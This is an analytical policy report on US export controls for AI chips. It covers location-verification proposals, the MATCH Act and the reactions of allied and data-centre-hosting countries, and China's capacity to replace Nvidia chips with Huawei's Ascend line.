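The mechanism can be outside the chip, despite its name. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written statements by companies and location signals as possible methods. Commerce chooses among them, and if it wanted to spare the industry, it could settle for periodic inspections and paperwork. The law would then add little to what Megaspeed has already undergone. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, rightly says that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can prepare for them.

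The signal method relies on the fact that no message travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes:

Greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 km away, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. Even the southern tip of China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds to answer. Nobody can fake a quick answer from far away without extracting the key from the chip.

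A slow response is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because ordinary network traffic can delay a message. A chip that never responds might be in China, in a warehouse or behind a strict firewall, so officials would have to treat the lack of response as a reason to visit, not as proof of a crime. This would still help them a great deal, because an officer who now has to choose among hundreds of sites could start with those where chips had stopped responding.

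The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's software suggests that Foster is right about the basic technology.

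Customers choose whether to install that software, Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia plans to use it on more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of the millions it has sold. Smugglers will not install it, so a voluntary system mostly locates the chips of honest operators, who use it to monitor their machines. It could help enforcement if Nvidia made installation a condition of sale or if Commerce accepted it as the mechanism that the law requires.

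Privacy and security objections deserve more weight than the industry's doubts about feasibility. Foreign customers may fear that a chip that responds to an American server could also leak their data or let Washington switch it off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over such fears in July 2025, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors and argued that kill switches would create a weakness hackers could exploit.

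To check a chip's location, a server sends it a number, which the chip signs and returns. The delay shows only roughly where the chip is. The check doesn't need to reveal what the customer is computing or let the server disable the chip, and independent experts could inspect the code to confirm that it does neither. Some customers will remain suspicious whatever the experts find, particularly because later laws could require more than a location check.

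Cost is less of a problem for signals than for inspections. If the checks added $100 to a chip that sells for $30,000, the price would rise by a third of one percent. Commerce would also need people to follow up on failed checks, who may cost more than the technology. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, treats cost-effectiveness as one of the main tests of location verification, along with whether it works.

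Location checks would not stop renting, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. To stop it, BIS has to rely on operators to know who their customers are. Big cloud companies will probably comply with the November rule, since losing access to new Nvidia chips would ruin them, and open renting by large Chinese companies should fall sharply after 17 February 2027. Smaller operators and customers who hide their identity will keep some of the renting going. Chinese companies will most likely get fewer chips abroad and pay more for them.

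The effect of tracking will come later. If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026 with the March deadline, Commerce could wait until December 2027 before requiring any mechanism. The requirement would apply only to chips that companies export or transfer from then on. It would not cover the millions already abroad unless someone moves them again or Nvidia adds the checks through a software update.

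## Whether allies and other chip-buying countries will follow

American officials need other governments to search a warehouse in Malaysia or stop a Dutch engineer from repairing a machine in Shanghai. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can bargain harder than most because they make things China needs to produce chips, and Washington has to ask them to limit what they supply. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the Gulf states mostly buy American chips or host the data centres that run on them, so Washington can cut off their supply.

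### What the four suppliers control now

The argument with the Netherlands is about lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, and has never been allowed to sell one to China. It also sells older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can make advanced chips too if a factory exposes each layer several times. FDD Action (2026) argues that China imported hundreds of older DUV machines for this purpose because Dutch and Japanese controls were looser than American ones.

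The Dutch have tightened their export rules three times. In June 2023 they decided to restrict the best immersion machines, and the restrictions took full effect in January 2024. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* attributes that decision to American pressure and claims that Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the talks. In September 2024 the government extended its licensing requirement to ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines, which the United States had restricted on its own a year earlier, the South China Morning Post reported. It added some measuring and inspection tools in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*.

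A licence requirement still lets officials approve sales, and ASML has kept a large Chinese business. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) puts China at roughly 20 percent of ASML's 2026 revenue. For 2025, CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* gives 27 percent and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 percent. The 33 percent figure probably counts only machine sales, while the 27 percent figure also includes maintenance income.

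Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 and added more items in May 2025. Ministers have said the rules do not target any particular country. Tokyo Electron, whose machines coat, etch and clean wafers, made roughly two-fifths of its sales in China in the year to March 2025, so it had more to lose than ASML.

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Since December 2024 they have needed an American licence to sell it to China, because the US control also covers foreign-made memory. Both companies also run large memory plants in China that depend on American tools. At the end of 2025, BIS replaced its standing permission for those tools with yearly approvals. The Korean government has put most of its effort into keeping the plants supplied.

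In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its list of organisations that need a government permit to buy sensitive goods. Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, earns only about a tenth of its revenue in China and had already stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers under American pressure. Taiwan also relies on the United States for weapons, so it has much less reason to resist American controls than the Netherlands does.

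The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for AI, and Taiwan has endorsed it without signing, according to The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. Membership is weak evidence that a country will follow American export controls. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed his country's declaration in June 2026 during a trip to Washington on which he also complained about a bill in Congress that would force the Netherlands to match American rules.

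### What the MATCH Act would require

That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, was introduced in April 2026 with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. One of them, the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, complained in a statement published by Senate Democrats that American curbs on chipmaking tools are stricter than those of allies, which "puts American companies last". When a company such as Applied Materials in California loses a Chinese order because of the curbs, a foreign competitor may fill it.

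The bill has changed since April. The fullest later text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, filed in June for the House defence bill. It works in this order, counting from the day the Act becomes law:

1. Within 90 days, the Commerce and State departments list the tools and the Chinese factories that warrant controls.
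2. American diplomats meanwhile ask the allies that make such tools to adopt matching controls, and report to Congress on progress by day 120.
3. By day 240, the departments either certify that every one of those allies has matched the controls or name those that have not.
4. If they cannot certify this, Commerce must extend American controls to tools from the countries named.

Commerce can delay the third step once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps towards matching controls.

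The list of tools must include any machine or component that China and the other countries of concern do not make in large numbers with comparable quality. It must also include everything in two existing entries for chipmaking equipment, 3B001 and 3B002, and further lithography machines from a third entry. The text drops one of the third entry's technical conditions, so almost every immersion machine appears to count.

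Allies would have to refuse nearly all sales of listed tools to anywhere in China. They would also have to refuse nearly all sales of any item under American jurisdiction, listed or not, to "key" factories. The text uses that term for a group that includes plants that make advanced chips, plants of certain companies already under American restrictions, and Chinese makers of chipmaking tools. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt as long as those companies still own them, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep equipping their existing plants but would face the controls at any new ones.

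Commerce would regulate ASML through a broader form of the foreign direct product rule, which already covers chips made in Taiwan. Under the June text, the rule would cover a foreign machine if it has any controlled American content or contains a chip presumed to come from American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. ASML also gets its DUV light sources from its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, and the text suggests restricting what foreign manufacturers may do with essential components like these.

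Commerce could lift the controls on an ally once that country adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its rules.

### The softer rule on servicing

A ban on servicing lithography machines would hurt China's two large memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, sooner than a ban on sales, because the machines need constant adjustment and spare parts. IO+ reports that the two companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

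The April bill would have stopped ASML from servicing existing Chinese customers, according to the South China Morning Post. Baumgartner offered a substitute before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) instead required a licence for servicing at key factories. The committee approved the bill 36 to 8.

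| Provision | Bill as introduced, April 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| First list of tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing of machines in key factories | Banned | Licence required |
| Cryogenic etch tools | Named and banned throughout China | No longer named |
| Chinese companies | Five named | Mostly defined by what they make |

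How much softer the licence requirement would be depends on how officials review applications. The June text sets a presumption of denial for sales but only requires a licence for servicing. However, Commerce would also have to certify to Congress each year that servicing licences are reviewed "under the same standard". Because that phrase comes right after a line about presumption of denial, a strict official could read it as an instruction to refuse. "Servicing" also covers remote software updates, training and maintenance advice as well as repairs. Faisal reports that some observers expect Washington to grant the licences anyway, because a large fall in Chinese chip output could push up prices worldwide.

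ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Maintaining and upgrading installed machines made up 28 percent of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026. If China's share of that work equals its share of total revenue, the direct loss would be:

0.28 × 0.20 = 5.6 percent of revenue

Dassen's figure is more than twice as high, probably because Chinese factories would also stop buying machines that nobody could maintain. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the whole bill, as it stood in October, would put up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

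On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had warned that the Act was too broad and might have to wait until next year. The House's final defence bill nevertheless includes the Act, so it probably has an 85 percent chance of becoming law by the end of January. That is slightly lower than the chance for the ban on Blackwell sales, because negotiators could still drop only the Act.

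It is less certain which version would become law. According to reports in November, allies would still have 150 days, although the House texts had allowed 240 since April. American Compass described the version in the Senate's package of amendments as stronger than the House committee's. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027 and the 240 days on 17 August, or on 16 October with the extension.

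### How the suppliers have reacted

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since the spring, in increasingly strong terms. In May Sjoerdsma wrote to parliament that he objected to its reach beyond American borders. In June he told reporters that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by November his ministry was calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Later that month Sjoerdsma told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do."

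He was due back in Washington on 9 and 10 December, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami a few days later. France, Germany and the European Commission support the Dutch. If the bill passes anyway, the Netherlands will formally ask the United States not to enforce it. That request has some chance of success, given how long Commerce hesitated over Megaspeed.

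Dutch officials accept controls in principle, but they want to judge each sale themselves and to agree on new restrictions voluntarily with other countries. Their reasons are partly sovereignty and partly the risk of Chinese retaliation. According to CSIS, the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, in late 2025, partly because of the American Affiliates Rule. China retaliated, and the resulting shortage stopped production at Honda plants in Mexico. ASML could also get into legal trouble in China, whose blocking rules let the government forbid companies from complying with foreign restrictions.

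The Netherlands and Japan appear able to apply unilateral controls on goods outside the Wassenaar lists, although CSIS writes that they cannot. In 2023, both countries restricted chipmaking tools that Wassenaar members had not agreed to control, and the Dutch used a national regulation that European law allows on security grounds. Writing a new regulation takes time and political will, and CSIS is more persuasive about these obstacles. It argues that American tariffs and repeated threats to invade a NATO ally would make it hard for Dutch politicians to be seen obeying Washington.

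Japan, which has usually moved quietly on these matters, has argued about the bill much less publicly, though Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could all lose Chinese business. South Korea's interests are mixed. The bill's exemption for existing plants would protect those that Samsung and SK Hynix have in China, and the bill would hold back their Chinese competitors, CXMT and YMTC, during a severe shortage of memory chips. But both South Korean companies also sell into the Chinese market and have reason to fear retaliation. Taiwan has the least at stake because it makes few of the tools in question.

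A quiet compromise may suit several of these governments. The June text added a requirement to consult allies about the list, and it lets the departments send their certifications to Congress confidentially. It also accepts allied controls that have "the same practical effect" as American ones, even if the written rules differ. The Netherlands could refuse more licences without announcing a new rule, and an American administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could certify that as enough.

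### The countries that host data centres

The five countries in BIS's November rule (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil) have little to bargain with because they make nothing essential to China's chip factories. They can buy Chinese chips instead of American ones, but Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, lower their status under the export rules, and impose new licence requirements on chips. It could also put foreign people and companies that take part in evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily bar exports to them. For a country like Malaysia, which sells large amounts of electronics to the United States, import restrictions would probably cost more than losing AI chips.

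Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. Without that evidence, a government cannot easily show that it has fixed the problem. Because the rule is three weeks old, what the five governments did before it is a better guide to their behaviour than any first reaction.

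Malaysia has gone furthest in following American controls. Since July 2025, anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or shipping them through it, has needed a permit and has had to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The rule does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the country. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced a national project using Huawei's AI chips. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day, shortly after Washington had warned that using such chips anywhere might break American rules.

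Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but that it will not let companies use Singapore to deceive suppliers. Its police have therefore relied on fraud law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with lying about the final destination of servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The investigation of Megaspeed also concerns suspected fraud. Fraud law lets Singapore help Washington in individual cases without adopting American policy, but it does little to stop a buyer who tells the truth and rents the chips to a Chinese company.

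Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil do not appear to have a permit rule like Malaysia's. Indonesia hosted the Blackwell chips that served INF Tech. TikTok is backing a very large data centre in the north-eastern Brazilian state of Ceará, which may help explain why Brazil is on the list despite being so far from the suspected smuggling routes. These governments want the investment and jobs and have no particular reason to care whether the tenant is Chinese.

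Lenders may act before any of the governments do, since even a bank that disagrees with American policy may worry that a borrower will never receive its chips. Paktechstan, the outlet that carried Faisal's article, reported in late November that the American curbs had frozen billions of dollars in loans for Asian data centres meant for ByteDance and Alibaba.

### The withdrawn draft of March 2026

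Eight months before the November rule, Commerce considered a much broader scheme. According to press reports in early March 2026, a draft would have required a licence for AI chips going almost anywhere in the world, with stricter conditions for larger purchases:

| Size of purchase | Reported treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips | Simple review |
| Larger clusters | Clearance in advance, with conditions such as site visits |
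| More than about 200,000 GB300s for one company in one country | Promises from the host government on security, and investment in American AI |

A thousand GB300s have a combined TPP of 60 million, five times the November rule's threshold for renting to Chinese companies. The lightest tier was therefore generous, and a smuggler could have used it repeatedly through small companies. But the scheme treated allies and suspected transit countries alike, and the largest buyers would have needed their governments to negotiate with Washington.

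Commerce withdrew the draft in mid-March, about a week after the reports. The draft was the second worldwide licensing scheme to fail in a year. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule, set fixed national allocations, which the draft would have replaced with case-by-case deals. The November rule dropped the worldwide approach and named five countries.

### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed American licences to import advanced AI chips since 2023, because American officials feared that the chips, or access to them, would reach China. Both countries have money and cheap energy, which American AI companies want. During Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, the two governments announced large data-centre projects, and the press reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 leading Nvidia chips a year.

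Actual approvals came later and were smaller. In November 2025 Commerce authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Each authorisation allowed up to 2.1 billion TPP (35,000 × 60,000), 2.7 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical country over three years.

G42 and Humain made concessions in return. G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and Humain's chief executive promised not to buy from Huawei. The Emirates and Qatar joined Pax Silica in January 2026. These are real changes, but they are easier for a company that needs American chips than for ASML, which would be giving up customers. It is also unclear how well anyone will check who uses the computing power, which Chinese customers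 could rent through intermediaries. The rule on remote access has applied in the Gulf too since November.

### Does American pressure work?

People who think it does can point to chipmaking tools, where allies have matched every major American rule, usually within about a year.

| American rule | Allied measure | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | 9 |
| October 2022 | Netherlands, January 2024 | 15 |
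| October 2023 | Netherlands, September 2024 | 11 |
| December 2024 | Netherlands, April 2025 | 4 |
| December 2024 | Japan, May 2025 | 6 |

The Dutch did not copy every American control, and they still license sales that Washington would refuse. But they have a practical reason to follow, because without a Dutch rule ASML has to apply to Washington for a licence. Tom's Hardware describes the April 2025 measure as a way to ensure that the company would apply in The Hague instead. The MATCH Act relies on the same motive, since American controls on an ally's tools can end when the ally adopts its own.

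Only the last two allied measures in the table came within 240 days, and only the Dutch one of April 2025 came within 150. A government that had to consult parliament and other European countries would struggle to meet the shorter deadline even if it wanted to comply.

Others think Washington's reversals have made allies less willing to help. In January 2026 BIS opened the Chinese market to the H200, and three months later senators asked the Netherlands to give up sales of machines that are much older technology. IO+ reports that critics of the bill call this inconsistent. A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk commented that the executive branch has not substantially updated its controls since December 2024, while it argued over whether to sell H20s and H200s at all. Malaysia also has a grievance. It introduced its permit rule in the same week that the United States agreed to release the H20,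 but Washington still put Malaysia on the list of five sixteen months later.

The dates give this some support. The allied measures in the table, Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC, and Malaysia's permit rule all came before or during the week in mid-July 2025 when Washington released the H20 for sale to China, and none of these governments appears to have made a comparable move since. That does not prove that the release discouraged them. If Washington has issued no major new rule on chipmaking tools since December 2024, the allies have had nothing new to match. The best evidence that American reversals had undermined allied controls would be allies loosening them, and they have not done so.

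Staff shortages may matter as much as inconsistency. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back staff contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. The MATCH Act would give diplomats a few months to agree on detailed component lists with several countries, and CSIS doubts BIS still has the capacity for such talks.

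Past cases suggest that American pressure works, at least where American components or chips give Washington leverage. It has worked best when the United States had first accepted the same restriction itself. If the MATCH Act becomes law, there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that the Netherlands will require licences for more machines or more servicing by the end of 2027, and about a 25 percent chance that it will match the American rules fully. The United States is more likely to force compliance through controls on ASML's parts than the Netherlands is to either match the rules fully or openly defy them, unless the administration chooses to enforce those controls leniently.

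### Signs of following or drifting

Changes in rules, licences and trade are better evidence of whether other countries will follow the United States than speeches are. The Dutch government, for example, protested in 2026 but kept all its controls in place.

| Country | Sign that it is following | Sign that it is drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A new licensing regulation for servicing before the deadline | ASML redesigns machines to avoid American parts |
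| Japan | New items on its control list | Tokyo Electron gains orders that American companies had to refuse |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix keep their yearly US approvals without dispute | Requests to sell high-bandwidth memory to China |
| Taiwan | More Chinese companies on its permit list | Advanced chips reach Huawei through new intermediaries |
| Malaysia and Singapore | Permit rules that also cover renting, and convictions for diversion | Chip imports grow faster than data centres |
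| Gulf states | Independent audits of who uses the chips | Large purchases from Huawei |

ASML's sales to China are an imprecise measure of Dutch policy. They could fall because the Dutch government is refusing licences or because Chinese factories have enough machines in storage. A sudden rise in early 2027 would more likely come from customers rushing to buy before the deadline, as they did in 2023 before the first restrictions took full effect, than from a change in Dutch policy. The number of service licences refused would be a more direct measure, if the government published it.

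## Whether China can replace American chips

Washington wants its allies to withhold chipmaking machines because China is trying to make the chips it cannot freely buy. Chinese chips can already do some of the work of American ones, but China cannot make nearly enough of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which leads the Chinese effort, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together, the 2026 chips will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes this year.

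### Where Chinese production gets stuck

To make an AI chip, a factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer, cuts the wafer into dies and discards the defective ones. A packaging company then joins the good dies to memory, and programmers write the software that customers need to use the chip.

SMIC makes most of the chips that Huawei has manufactured in China. It lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it has to expose the finest layers several times, which is slower and more error-prone. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that TSMC achieves for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent. TSMC is improving too, so its density will probably remain about twice SMIC's until 2030.

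SMIC has more capacity than it needs to make Huawei's AI chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A small share of those would yield more than a million dies for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. Huawei is also equipping its own factories, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024 after spending almost nothing in 2022. But JP Morgan analysts, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, estimated that turning a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend takes about eight months, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC. Engineers in China therefore wait much longer to learn whether a change has worked.

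The share of dies that work is called the yield. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, it depends on the size of the die:

Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, compared with 12,700 for its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, which was Huawei's leading chip of 2025. The 950's smaller dies help explain why Huawei accepted a slower chip. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. Both Ascend chips have two dies, of about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C and 400 in the 950. By the same formula, 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work and 35 percent of the 950's. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so Huawei would get about three times as many working dies from each wafer. These estimates depend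 on the 70 percent figure, which is an assumption.

The worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has about a tenth of the world market for ordinary memory but is new to HBM. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in the H200. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people familiar with the work, who said that only 20 to 30 percent of the chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them said that CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Chinese companies can also buy foreign HBM through unofficial channels, at several times the normal price.

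Huawei partly avoids the shortage by making two versions of the 950. The 950PR probably uses a slower, cheaper kind of memory, with half the 910C's bandwidth. It is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but moves less data than producing the answer. The 950DT, which has HBM-class memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second, is better at producing the answer.

Packaging is China's strongest stage of chip production, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign chipmakers for decades. Huawei plans to quadruple performance from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in 2028, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. After that it hopes to stack one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, and the first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. A stack works only if both dies work,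 so at the defect rate above, about half of the stacks made from phone dies would be good, but fewer than 2 percent of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies would be.

Export controls barely restrict the machines used to bond stacked dies. Epoch AI reports that Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, got 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the last quarter. Nvidia is expected to stack its dies, which are denser than Huawei's, two years before Huawei does.

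Finally, Huawei's software platform, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. The 910C has about 80 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's H100, but according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well. The software could improve quickly, since Chinese AI companies that cannot get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and report faults in it.

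Huawei's Chinese rivals depend on the same suppliers as Huawei. Cambricon, the best known, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan expected SMIC to supply Cambricon with only 300,000 to 350,000 large dies. Cambricon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Huawei have all raised prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made expansion harder. If Huawei's rivals get more of CXMT's memory, Huawei gets less, so their growth adds little to China's total AI chip output until CXMT expands.

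### McGuire's model and the 2026 figures

In December 2025 McGuire compared the computing power that Huawei and Nvidia produce each year:

Computing power produced = number of chips × TPP of each chip

He took the TPP figures from the two companies' published plans. He used two scenarios for the number of Huawei chips, a median one based on the higher public estimates and an aggressive one with twice as many.

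| Year | Huawei, median | Huawei, aggressive | Nvidia | Aggressive case as a share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | about 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its output grows fivefold in two years, because Nvidia makes more chips and each new generation of them is much faster. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027. In the median scenario, Huawei's share falls to 1 percent in 2027.

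Huawei has made more chips than his median scenario assumed. Epoch AI puts its 2025 output at 800,000, the number McGuire had called very aggressive, and its 2026 output at 1.5 million, halfway between his scenarios. But more than two-thirds of the 2026 chips are 950s, which are slower than the 910C. McGuire's scenarios for 2026 come to roughly 650,000 and 1.3 million H200-equivalents, and Epoch AI's estimate to 880,000. (It counts in H100s, which compute as fast as H200s.)

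Nvidia will also make fewer chips than McGuire assumed, about 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H200s. Huawei's chips will have just under 4 percent of that computing power, or up to 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. McGuire's main conclusion has therefore held up, although he underestimated Huawei's chip production. Huawei alone is now producing more than twice the 400,000 H200-equivalents implied by his January 2026 calculation, so a million imported H200s would add about 115 percent to the year's supply, not 250 percent.

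His forecast for 2027 may need a larger correction. He assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year, because the next model, the Ascend 960, was not due until the fourth quarter. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the 960's training version forward by three quarters. The 960 should be about twice as fast as the 950, which would give it a TPP of about 16,000, slightly above the H200's. If Huawei made four million 960s and no 950s in 2027, its share would be about 4 percent instead of 2.

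That is an upper limit, because Huawei admits it cannot meet demand and a faster chip does not relieve the memory shortage. Huawei has about an 85 percent chance of selling a chip with at least the H200's TPP by the end of 2027, but only about a 10 percent chance of producing more than 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

### Foreign parts in Huawei's chips

The figures for 2025 and 2026 overstate what China can make by itself. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC before the controls tightened, mostly through a company that hid that Huawei was the customer. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. A 910C needs two dies and the older 910B needs one, so the chips shipped in those two years used at most about 2.2 million dies. SMIC made some of these, but TSMC's dies would in principle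 have been enough for all the chips.

Chinese companies also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung alone sent seven million in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and the deadline for full compliance. With eight stacks in each 910C, the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026, and estimates where the memory for this year's chips comes from:

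| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese HBM. The smuggling estimates are the weakest part of the table. Epoch AI assumes that two Samsung distributors earned their unusually high revenue by selling HBM to China at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. The total number of chips is better supported because it matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips this year.

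Other estimates for 2025 were much lower. McGuire cites the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 and people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. He also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel works, for a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, but he seems to have used the wrong year. Patel and colleagues counted available dies and memory stacks and estimated 805,000 for 2025. They estimated only 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026 because they assumed foreign HBM would run out.

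Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 looks far too low compared with a total of 1.5 million chips, but it is close to the 240,000 that Epoch AI thinks Huawei is making with Chinese HBM. Huawei made up most of the difference by using slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had thought unsuitable for leading models. Estimates of "Chinese AI chips" can therefore differ fivefold or more depending on whether they include chips with slower memory and foreign parts.

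### Joining weaker chips together

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them with fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, will connect 8,192 chips.

| System | Chips | Approximate computing power (H200-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
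| Nvidia NVL72 with GB300s | 72 | 180 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 310 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,100 |

In the first two systems, all the chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips. In a SuperPoD, neighbouring chips have fast connections, but data for a distant chip crosses shared links that can become congested. This congestion matters less for models made of many "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token. Engineers can spread the experts across many chips and try to keep related ones close together. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the whole system performs.

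Large clusters also use more electricity and more chips. China has enough electricity for them, but it is short of chips. If Huawei used every 950DT it makes in 2026, it could build 39 SuperPoDs. Clusters let one company train a large model on Chinese hardware, but they don't increase the country's total computing power.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300, about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the two provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei is therefore more competitive at running models than at training them.

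### How fast output could grow by 2030

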